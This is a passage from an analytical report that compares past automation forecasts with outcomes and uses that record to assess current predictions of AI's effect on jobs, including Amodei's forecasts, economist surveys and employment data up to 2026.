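| Home | Mitsubishi Research Institute, by 2003 | Work in every household | Widespread use | 2020 | Not by 2026 | At least +6 |
| Home | AI researchers, 2016 | Fold laundry as well and as fast as shop staff | Technical feasibility | 2022 | Not by 2026 | At least +4 |
| Factory | CIRP panel, about 1971 | Run a complete plant | Technical feasibility | 1985 | About 2001 | +16 |
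| Factory | Hunt and Hunt, 1983 | Factory work by at least 50,000 US robots | Widespread use | 1990 | 1994 | +4 |
| Factory | Engelberger, by 1983 | Factory work by 150,000 US robots | Widespread use | 1990 | 2005 | +15 |
| Road | RAND panel, 1964 | Drive cars | Commercial service | 2002 | 2020 | +18 |
| Road | Brin, 2012 | Drive members of the public | Commercial service | 2017 | 2020 | +3 |
| Road | Ford, 2016 | Run taxis without steering wheels | Commercial service | 2021 | Ford gave up in 2022 | At least +5 |
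| Road | Musk, 2019 | Run a million taxis | Widespread use | 2020 | Not by 2026 | At least +6 |

Nineteen of the 24 forecasts were too early, two were about right and three were too late. In 13 cases the event took, or has already taken, at least twice as long as the forecaster expected.

The medians below use the middle of each range, and the minimum error for events that have not happened.

| Kind of task | Forecasts | Median timing error (years) |
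|---|---|---|
| Records and signals | 3 | 0 |
| Road | 4 | At least +5.5 |
| Factory | 3 | +15 |
| Home | 5 | More than +15 |
| Language and reasoning, forecasts before 2000 | 5 | About +30 |
| Language and reasoning, forecasts since 2016 | 4 | −1.5 |
| All | 24 | At least +6 |

The overall median will rise as the open cases get older, but it would stop at 17 years even if none of the missing events ever happened.

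The median error depends more on which stage counts as success than on the best-known failures. Counting the earliest machine that could pass for a success changes seven rows (Dostert's error becomes −5, for example, and robot vacuums count as household help) and lowers the median to about +4.5. Requiring widespread use, where that makes sense, changes five rows and raises the median to at least +12. Removing the five best-known failures (Dostert's, Simon and Newell's two, Hinton's and Musk's) lowers the original median only from +6 to +5, and removing all the RAND forecasts leaves it at +6.

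### Which timing biases are real

All 12 forecasts about physical work in homes, in factories and on roads were too early, but the old forecasts about language and reasoning were even worse, so this record alone doesn't show a special bias about physical work. The 2016 survey is better evidence, because one group of researchers answered the same kind of question about both physical and language tasks. Their forecasts were three years too late for code and essays and at least four years too early for laundry.

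The change in forecasts about language and reasoning is large, and although the recent figures come from only four rows, other evidence supports the change. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that forecasters expected the best score in June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition problems, to be 12.7%, and that many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. That month Google announced a model that scored about 50%. But *The AI Risk Spectrum* overstates the pattern when it says researchers persistently underestimated AI for a decade, because over the same decade they expected driverless cars and laundry robots too soon. In 2025, experts also predicted that AI would save experienced programmers time in a trial where it slowed them down. The recent underestimates mainly concern what models can do in tests.

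Claims that machines could not do something have a poor reputation, largely because of Bar-Hillel on translation and Levy and Murnane on the left turn. Events can refute such a claim but never confirm it, so the claims that still stand are never counted as successes. Armstrong and Sotala recommend extracting a smaller, testable prediction. For example, the philosopher John Lucas argued that a theorem of Kurt Gödel's rules out AI altogether. They reduce this to a prediction that self-reference will cause problems for advanced AI that its programmers will have to deal with. Bar-Hillel's argument can be reduced in the same way to a prediction that machines would not match translators until they had general knowledge of the world, and that prediction came true.

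Five rows come from people or companies with robots or cars to sell. Their median error is at least +6, the same as for the other 19, but they typically looked only five years ahead and the others ten, so the sellers did worse relative to how far ahead they looked. The forecasts of factory robots in 1990 allow a more direct comparison, since everyone predicted the same quantity. Engelberger, who made robots, was 15 years too early, but so was the University of Michigan's Delphi panel. The robot makers' trade association did better than one of the two financial analysts.

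Enthusiasm may influence forecasts as much as money does. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* compared AGI researchers with other AI researchers who were equally optimistic relative to their own group. The AGI researchers predicted human-level AI about five years earlier at the optimistic end and at least sixty years earlier at the pessimistic end. Most of the predicted dates have not yet arrived, so nobody knows which group was more accurate.

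### What larger reviews found

People often joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala found some support for this, since 34 of the 95 forecasts they examined put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. A date in that range makes the forecaster's work look relevant but is unlikely to be proved wrong before the forecaster retires. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 forecasters whose life expectancy they could estimate, only 12 gave a date within five years of their expected death.

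Armstrong and Sotala's best-known result, that experts and non-experts give much the same dates, is wrong. Katja Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had misread a column in their spreadsheet. The column recorded whether a forecast relied on expert authority rather than, say, a model or an argument, but they took it to record whether the forecaster was an expert. As a result, Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks were in both groups. Sotala (2016) acknowledged the mistake in a post of the same title. The figures of 21 out of 62 and 13 out of 33 are therefore almost no evidence about expertise.

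Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by occupation. The share who put human-level AI 10 to 25 years away was 54% among AGI researchers, 47% among futurists, 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among everyone else. Half of that last group expected it to take more than 75 years. The groups are small, but they clearly differ. People working in the field tended to give earlier dates, though those dates aren't necessarily more accurate.

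Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, doubts the common claim that AI researchers have always promised too much. After reading histories of the field and many original forecasts, Muehlhauser placed the peak of hype between 1956 and 1973. The mathematician I. J. Good, for example, guessed in 1962 that an intelligent machine would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994. After 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a prospect for the next few decades. The excitement of the early 1980s was about expert systems, programs for narrow jobs such as configuring computer orders. One such system was saving its owner an estimated $40 million a year by 1986.

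The data on early optimism are also thin. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version of Armstrong and Sotala's collection with duplicates removed, contains 65 forecasts, only six of them from before 1980. The median forecast in the whole collection put human-level AI 30 years away. All six early forecasts expected it within that time, which would happen by chance about once in 64 times.

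Muehlhauser's best evidence against the claim that AI was constantly hyped is a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists. In it, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later still, so the field was not united in its optimism. But the median answer still fell before 2022, and no machine had reached that standard by then, so the typical respondent, not only the most optimistic, expected it too early.

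Two assessments of futurists' predictions reached nearly opposite conclusions. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* used work done for him by the research firm Arb Research, which checked predictions from the non-fiction of three science-fiction writers. Excluding unclear cases, 44% of Isaac Asimov's predictions looking at least 30 years ahead were correct, compared with 47% of Arthur C. Clarke's and 32% of Robert Heinlein's. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3’s predictive performance*, concluded that the results were not great but "weren't terrible either". The programmer Dan Luu scored people from Wikipedia's list of futurists and found accuracy of 7% for Kurzweil, 3% for the physicist Michio Kaku and 10% for Patrick Dixon.

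The two scorings cover different people and use different rules. Arb set aside near misses along with ambiguous cases, while Luu counted near misses as wrong. This can't explain most of the gap, because counting all 69 of Arb's unclear cases as wrong would lower the three writers' combined score only from 44% to 37%. The treatment of vague wording matters more. Arb accepted statements that something "may well" happen, and it gave undated predictions the author's average time horizon. Luu would not score some of these predictions.

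Kurzweil is the only futurist whom Karnofsky and Luu both discuss. Karnofsky rates Kurzweil's record somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine", based on volunteers' ratings of his forecasts for 2009 and 2019. Luu found that only 3 of 105 forecasts for 2019 had an average rating that rounded to "true". Karnofsky also gave credit for "weakly true", which is reasonable for his question of whether thoughtful people can say anything useful about the distant future. But someone deciding whether to train for an occupation needs the date and details to be right, so Luu's stricter rules are more useful for judging automation forecasts.

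Luu concludes that accurate forecasters know their subject in depth and study their own mistakes. One example is the programmer Steve Yegge, who got about half of his 2004 predictions right. But Luu picked the successful forecasters from memory, and acknowledges that this could bias the comparison. Deep knowledge was not enough for Engelberger, whose forecasts for both homes and factories were far too early.

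### How errors of scope arise

Treating a task as an occupation and ignoring growth in demand are easiest to understand together. Suppose a task takes up a share *s* of the working time in a job, and a machine saves a fraction *c* of the time spent on that task. The work needed per unit of output falls to 1 − *sc* of what it was. Employment stays the same if demand grows by a factor of

1 / (1 − *sc*)

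Weaving took up nearly all of weavers' working time, and automation removed 98% of the labor it required, so demand for cloth had to grow fifty-fold to keep them all employed. If software did all the reading of medical scans, and reading takes 36% of radiologists' time, the number of scans would have to grow by 56% to keep all radiologists employed. If reading takes two-thirds of their time, the number would have to triple. Hinton's advice in effect treated reading scans as the whole job, in which case no amount of growth would be enough.

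Forecasters can also rely too much on rising demand to maintain employment. Demand has often grown enough to do this, but it may not in a particular occupation. Employment of translators, for example, rose until 2018 but then fell.

Another error is to treat a restricted service as a general one. The Georgetown program had 250 dictionary items, the early programs that beat radiologists looked for a single disease, and the first driverless taxis served one set of suburbs. In the table, this distinction makes a difference of about seven and a half years between the median for the earliest plausible success and the median for widespread use. The opposite mistake is to dismiss a service because it is restricted. Sceptics who waited for machine translation to reach human quality missed most of its growth.

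Forecasts that leave out cost and law suffer mainly when the machine already works, as with the cost of installing factory robots and the rules on who may read medical scans. These omissions mattered less in forecasts of home robots, because nobody knew how to build a robot housemaid. Even a law allowing them and a generous subsidy would not have put one in every kitchen by 1988.

### Why the errors recur

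**Moravec's paradox** is the most popular explanation for why the automation of physical work has lagged. In a 1988 book, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He argued that people find seeing and moving easy only because animals have been evolving these abilities for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old.

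This fits the 2016 survey but not the older forecasts. If reasoning is easy for machines, forecasts about it should have been fairly accurate, yet those made before 2000 were about 30 years too early. Moravec's example of intelligence tests fits his argument poorly, since machines did not reach the RAND panel's standard until the 2020s at the earliest.

AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* objects that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. Researchers discuss tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, or the reverse, but ignore those that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices. This omission makes difficulty for people and difficulty for machines appear inversely related. The essay also notes that computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until it improved suddenly around 2012.

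Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, defends a narrower version of the paradox, in which a skill should be hard to automate if it is old and if being better at it greatly helped animals to survive and reproduce. Age alone is not enough, because communication is ancient and computers exchange data far faster than people can. As a practical test, Erdil proposes that tasks at which the best people are far better than the average person should be automated earlier, because evolution leaves little variation in skills it has strongly favoured. Erdil therefore expected mathematical reasoning and software engineering to be automated before plumbing, car repair and surgery. Events since then have gone that way, although progress in mathematics and programming was already visible in December 2024. But the theory gives an order without dates. It also does not explain why robots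 could weld car bodies decades before they could fold shirts, when both tasks require seeing and handling objects. Welding came first because engineers could control the surroundings.

**Polanyi's paradox** is the philosopher Michael Polanyi's observation that people know more than they can tell. Levy and Murnane's argument about the left turn rests on it. The paradox explains why payments and legal searches were automated early, since people could state the rules for them. It does not explain why Simon and Newell's forecast for chess was 30 years too early. The rules of chess fit on a page, but a strong player has to search an enormous number of positions.

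Polanyi's paradox also doesn't explain language models, which learned to write from examples without anyone stating the rules. Brookings' *Why gen AI can’t fully replace us (for now)* argues that the limit remains because these systems learn from documents, and much practical skill is never documented. This is plausible for a plumber's sense of how far a rusted joint will turn, but weaker for work that leaves good records, such as reading scans. Software has learned to do that from the images and the doctors' reports, without doctors having to explain how they see a tumour.

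**The effort needed to remove the last errors** explains the delay between demonstration and service. Suppose a driverless car needs rescuing once every 100 miles, and a safe service requires no more than one rescue every million miles. The error rate must then fall tenfold four times. If each tenfold reduction takes two and a half years, the service arrives ten years after a car that already handles 99 miles out of 100. An observer who thinks the work is 99% done will expect it much sooner. Bar-Hillel gave a similar warning about translation, and driverless cars followed a similar course between Google's announcement in 2010 and Waymo's public service in 2020.

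This explanation applies only where mistakes have serious consequences. Users of free translation, for example, tolerate errors. It also doesn't explain delays before the first demonstration, as with computer chess, or slow sales of machines that worked, as with factory robots.

Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish between progress through "grind", meaning known methods plus time and money, and progress that needs a new insight. People are fairly good at predicting grind, and the RAND panel's best forecasts were of that kind. Dostert treated translation as grind when it needed a different method. But the distinction is much clearer in hindsight. Researchers had worked out most of the ideas behind deep learning by the end of the 1980s, but the breakthrough in vision had to wait for faster processors, so a forecaster in 1990 could have known about the ideas without realizing they would work.

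## What the record implies for current forecasts of AI and jobs

Current forecasts of AI's effect on work range from mass unemployment by 2030 to a change too small to notice. Most of them combine claims about what AI will be able to do, how soon employers will use it, and how many jobs will disappear as a result. Since 2016 experts have mostly underestimated what AI could do with text and code, but forecasts of widespread use have usually been too early and forecasts of job losses too high. In mid-2026 US unemployment was still low, although employers were hiring fewer young people into the occupations most exposed to AI.

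### The main forecasts

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of all code within three to six months and might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve months. Fortune (2025) noted that companies would still need programmers to specify what the code should do.

Two months later, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, or between May 2026 and May 2030. Elon Musk went further that August, calling a prediction that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030 "about right".

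Amodei's own economists are much calmer. In July 2026, Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, forecast that unemployment would not be noticeably higher a year later, "at least not because of AI", because AI's abilities are still very uneven (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*). No job in the government's O*NET database has all of its tasks done by Anthropic's model, Claude.

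Academic economists also expect gradual change. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in companies or policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Participants gave probabilities for three scenarios of what AI could do by the end of 2030, as cheaply and reliably as people:

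- Slow: AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
- Moderate: AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, robots wash dishes as quickly as people, and robotaxis can drive anywhere.
- Rapid: AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory.

The economists gave these scenarios average probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%. They also forecast the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. The rate was about 62% in early 2026, and their median forecasts were 61.0% for 2030 and 58.3% for 2050. They expected 55.0% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid.

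Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of that seven-point fall, or about 10 million jobs, to AI, and the rest to ageing and other trends. They compared the rapid scenario with the slow one, in which the economists expected a rate of 59.2%. The difference is 4.2 points, or 60% of the fall. In a population of 270 million adults, that is about 11 million people. The economists' overall forecast for 2050 is only 0.9 points below their forecast for the slow scenario, so the same method implies that they expect AI to remove about 2.4 million people from the labour force.

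The Forecasting Research Institute, which helped run that survey, also questions the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group of experts, every month. In 2025 the panel's median expert expected workers to use generative AI for 18% of US working hours in 2030, up from about 4% in November 2024. The panel also expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% if the earlier trend continued.

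In another round of questions, the panel forecast the share of new hires at 15 leading technology companies who would have no more than a year's experience. That share was 15% in 2019 and 2023 but had since fallen to 7%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected it to stay near 7% until 2040. Some experts attributed this to AI and others to the economy.

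| Forecast | What AI can do | Use | Effect on employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, March 2025 | Write nearly any code | 90% of code by September 2025, perhaps all by March 2026 | None stated |
| Amodei, May 2025 | Most entry-level office work | Fast enough to replace staff within one to five years | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs gone, unemployment of 10–20% |
| McCrory, July 2026 | Many tasks, but no whole job | Mostly alongside people | No noticeable rise in unemployment from AI by July 2027 |
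| Economists, 2025–2026 | 61% chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030 | Slow, as with electricity | Participation of 61.0% in 2030 and 58.3% in 2050 |
| LEAP experts, 2025 | 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 | 18% of working hours in 2030 | White-collar jobs up 2% by 2030, few junior hires in technology |

### Amodei's forecast about code

The forecast about code is the only one whose full period has passed. Nobody counts all the code written worldwide, but the forecast that AI would write 90% of it by September 2025 was almost certainly wrong. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei later claimed only that AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies, which adopt new AI tools earlier than almost anyone else.

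The forecast was much more accurate about what AI could do, since some experienced programmers had stopped writing code by hand by 2026. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI had progressed about as fast as he expected, give or take "a year or two". An error of that size is small for a ten-year forecast but very large for a forecast of the next three to six months.

The jobs forecast is unresolved. Its earliest date has passed without the predicted rise in unemployment, which was 4.2% in June 2026, but its latest date is more than three years away. Amodei has also changed the forecast. In May 2026 he suggested that if AI does 90% of a job, people will do the remaining 10% and become ten times as productive. Demand would then have to rise tenfold to keep everyone employed. A month later he was again warning of lasting job losses.

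### Which past errors apply to which claims

The record gives little reason to doubt forecasts that AI will soon be able to do most office tasks that involve text, data or code. If anything, experts are still too cautious about these tasks. LEAP's median expert expected AI to solve 33% of a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030, but a new OpenAI model reached that score on one version of the set before the forecast was published.

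For physical work, by contrast, experts have consistently expected robots too soon. This makes the economists' scenarios hard to interpret, because AI could do any freelance software job in 2030 while robots still have trouble washing dishes, and respondents had to choose the scenario that fitted best overall. The economists also expected that, if progress is rapid, the share of workers in skilled trades and industrial jobs would fall from 13% to 8% by 2050, while the white-collar share would stay near 20%. If robots lag behind language models again, office jobs could shrink first. The AI experts and superforecasters did expect the white-collar share to fall under rapid progress, to 18% and 16% respectively.

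Forecasts of use tend to be too early. Amodei's five-year limit leaves employers little time to reorganise work. The economists most often defended their modest forecasts by pointing to the decades it took electricity, cars and personal computers to affect productivity. LEAP's 18% is the share of working hours in which workers would get some help from AI. If AI saved a quarter of the time in those hours, the total saving would be 4.5% of working time over about six years, which is less than ordinary productivity growth saves in that period.

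Errors of scope matter most for the employment forecasts. Amodei's forecast resembles the RAND panel's failed forecast that office automation would displace a quarter of the workforce. A more recent example is a study that classed about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable to being moved abroad. Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and McCrory point out that most of those jobs were still growing healthily ten years later.

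Better forecasts of AI progress would leave much of the disagreement about its economic effects unresolved. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the economy in 2050 mainly because they disagreed about what very capable AI would do to it, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve. Even assuming rapid progress, the economists' combined forecasts put an 80% probability on labor force participation in 2050 being between about 45% and 65%.

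### Amodei's jobs forecast in numbers

Suppose a country has 100 entry-level office jobs in May 2025, and AI lets employers produce the same output with half the staff. If every employer has adopted AI by May 2030 and customers buy no more than before, 50 jobs remain, as in Amodei's forecast.

In the next scenario, adoption takes ten years instead of five. This delay is fairly ordinary, since more than half of the 24 forecasts compared earlier took at least twice as long as expected to come true. Cheaper work may also lead customers to buy more, which creates some new jobs. The table shows how many jobs are left in 2030 if adoption proceeds at a steady pace.

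| Time until all employers have adopted AI | No extra demand | Extra demand replaces half of the lost jobs | Extra demand creates 1.5 jobs for each one lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 50 | 75 | 125 |
| 10 years | 75 | 88 | 113 |
| 20 years | 88 | 94 | 106 |

The same technology can therefore halve the number of jobs by 2030 or increase it by a quarter. Slower adoption only delays the loss. If adoption takes ten years and demand does not grow, the number of jobs still falls to 50, but not until 2035. Whether any jobs are lost depends on demand. With full adoption, customers would have to buy twice as much to keep all 100 people employed.

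Employers could make even the steepest cut without dismissing anyone. If a quarter of entry-level staff leave each year, employers normally hire 25 people a year to keep 100 jobs filled. To cut ten jobs a year, they would hire 15 people in the first year, falling to five in the fifth as the workforce shrinks. Existing staff would hardly notice the cut, but school and college leavers would find fewer openings.

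The two parts of Amodei's forecast are also hard to reconcile. The US labour force has about 167 million people, so 10% unemployment would mean nearly 10 million more people out of work than in June 2026. For the loss of half of entry-level white-collar jobs to account for that whole increase, there would have to be almost 20 million such jobs. The country has only about 34 million white-collar workers at all levels by Karger and colleagues' definition, which covers business and analytical work. Including clerks and sales staff would raise that number, but many of the people who lost or never got entry-level jobs would find other work. Unemployment of 10%, let alone 20%, would probably require heavy job losses among experienced workers too.

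### The case that history is a poor guide

Most of the failed forecasts concerned machines that somebody had to build and install. Factory robots were expensive to install, and Waymo still has to map each new city. But a better language model can reach existing customers through a software update. The closest historical parallels may be the RAND panel's forecasts for legal searches and links between stores and banks, which were roughly on time.

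Language models also do many different kinds of work. Amodei calls AI a "general labor substitute". Nilsson made the same argument in 1984, when no machine came close to fitting that description. He said that intelligent machines could do the new jobs as well as the old ones.

AI agents have recently improved fast at completing whole pieces of paid work. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects, measuring how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the figure for the next-best models in its comparison.

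Such a rise can make a useless tool worth using. Suppose a project takes a person ten hours, checking the AI's version takes one hour, and the person does the project from scratch if that version isn't good enough. At a success rate of 2.5%, the average project takes 1 + 0.975 × 10 = 10.75 hours of human time, so using AI wastes time. At 41.3%, it takes 1 + 0.587 × 10 = 6.9 hours, a saving of 31%. The break-even success rate is 10%, which the best agents passed only after October 2025. If many kinds of office work followed a similar path, employment figures from before 2026 would be of little use for predicting what happens next.

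This is a strong argument about what AI can do, a fairly good one about how quickly people will start using it, and a weaker one about jobs. A freelance project comes with a brief and ends with a finished product, but office workers also have to find out what a client wants, agree on it with colleagues and answer for mistakes. AI also fails at most of the projects, so somebody has to check all of them.

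### How much employers use AI

Data on adoption support the claim that AI spreads quickly, but much less of the work changes than the number of users suggests. In late 2024 Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including accounting, journalism and software development. Their paper, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), reports that even where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40% of workers had used one at work, but only 7% did so every day.

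Employers made a large difference to chatbot use. Where they encouraged chatbots, paid for a company version and trained their staff, 93% of workers had used one and 28% used one daily. Yet only 19% said they saved more than an hour a day. Most users spent the time they saved on other tasks, and some had new tasks, such as checking the chatbot's output.

Massenkoff and McCrory compared the tasks language models could do with the tasks people used Claude for. In early 2026 language models could in theory speed up 94% of the tasks in computing and mathematical occupations, but people regularly used Claude for only 33%. The share was 75% for computer programmers, while 30% of all workers, including cooks and mechanics, were in jobs where it was zero. People also use other companies' models, so the real gap between capability and use is smaller, but it is unlikely to disappear. Some of the obstacles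 are legal. A language model could help authorise repeat prescriptions, but Massenkoff and McCrory found no sign of anyone using Claude for this.

The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) likewise finds that companies are adopting AI faster, but unevenly across the economy. So companies still take time to reorganise work after buying software, even though they have no machines to install.

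### Employment, hiring and pay up to 2026

The most detailed US evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, followed 3.5 to 5 million workers at the same firms until June 2026 and found no general loss of jobs. Total employment at these firms had grown by about 6% since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

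Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three fifths (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

Employers had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, as in the example of the 100 office jobs. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people used Claude to do tasks for them. Where people used it more as an assistant, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced staff. Base pay hardly changed, though the data leave out bonuses and shares.

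AI could explain this pattern, but so could other causes. Some critics blame the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022 and 2023. Brynjolfsson and colleagues disputed this in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, and their newer figures strengthen their case. Young people's employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, and the gap is the same after adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. It also kept growing long after rates had peaked.

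Education is a more serious problem, because when Brynjolfsson and colleagues took account of the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap halved to 9 points and was barely distinguishable from chance. Young graduates may be having a hard time for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI is best at the kind of knowledge people learn from books and courses, so adjusting for education could also hide part of AI's effect. The gap also calls for caution because exposed and unexposed occupations had already moved apart at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and because it is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's data.

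The Danish study is the strongest evidence against AI as the cause. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline in young people's employment in exposed occupations, but it was no steeper at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at those that did not. Chatbots had no measurable effect on users' pay or hours, and the data rule out an average effect of more than 2%. Workers who used chatbots were somewhat more likely to move into better-paid occupations, but too few moved to raise average pay.

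These results make it unlikely that chatbots were directly replacing junior staff in Denmark by the end of 2024, when the data end. They do not cover the AI agents of 2025 and 2026. Comparing workplaces can also miss an effect that reaches all of them, for example if employers that don't yet use AI stop hiring because they expect to need fewer people.

Using a US government household survey, Massenkoff and McCrory reached a conclusion between the two. They found no significant rise in unemployment among workers in exposed occupations compared with workers in occupations with little or no exposure, and their method would have detected a difference of about one percentage point. But after ChatGPT's release, people aged 22 to 25 were 14% less likely than in 2022 to start a new job in an exposed occupation. That result was barely statistically significant, and workers over 25 showed no such fall.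 This drop in hiring can easily fail to show up in unemployment figures by occupation, because someone who has never had a job has no previous occupation to report, and some young people go back to college instead of looking for work. In July 2026 McCrory reported that newer data still showed no rise in unemployment and that hiring of young workers in exposed occupations had weakened over the previous year.

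Other recent work is also divided. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, a study of government records by Tucker (2026) shows a similar pattern by age and industry, and Hyman and colleagues (2026) found tentative signs of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California, which would be more worrying than slower hiring. By contrast, Humlum and Vestergaard cite a survey by Yotzov and colleagues (2026) in which many firms had adopted generative AI but saw little effect on their employment. Brookings warns against reading much into any of these early results, since lasting effects would probably take years to appear. The same caution applies to studies that found no effect.

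So far, the job losses that AI may have caused are small compared with Amodei's forecast. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of ADP's sample, and a little over half of them were in the more exposed occupations. Even if AI caused the entire shortfall, it would amount to roughly 1% of all jobs in the sample, while unemployment of 10% would require nearly another 6% of the labour force to be out of work. The shortfall grew by four percentage points in the 11 months to June 2026. At that pace it would reach about 36% by May 2030, which would severely hurt people starting their careers but be less than the loss of half of all entry-level jobs. The pace could rise or fall, and nearly all of the data come from before AI agents could complete more than a small share of freelance projects.
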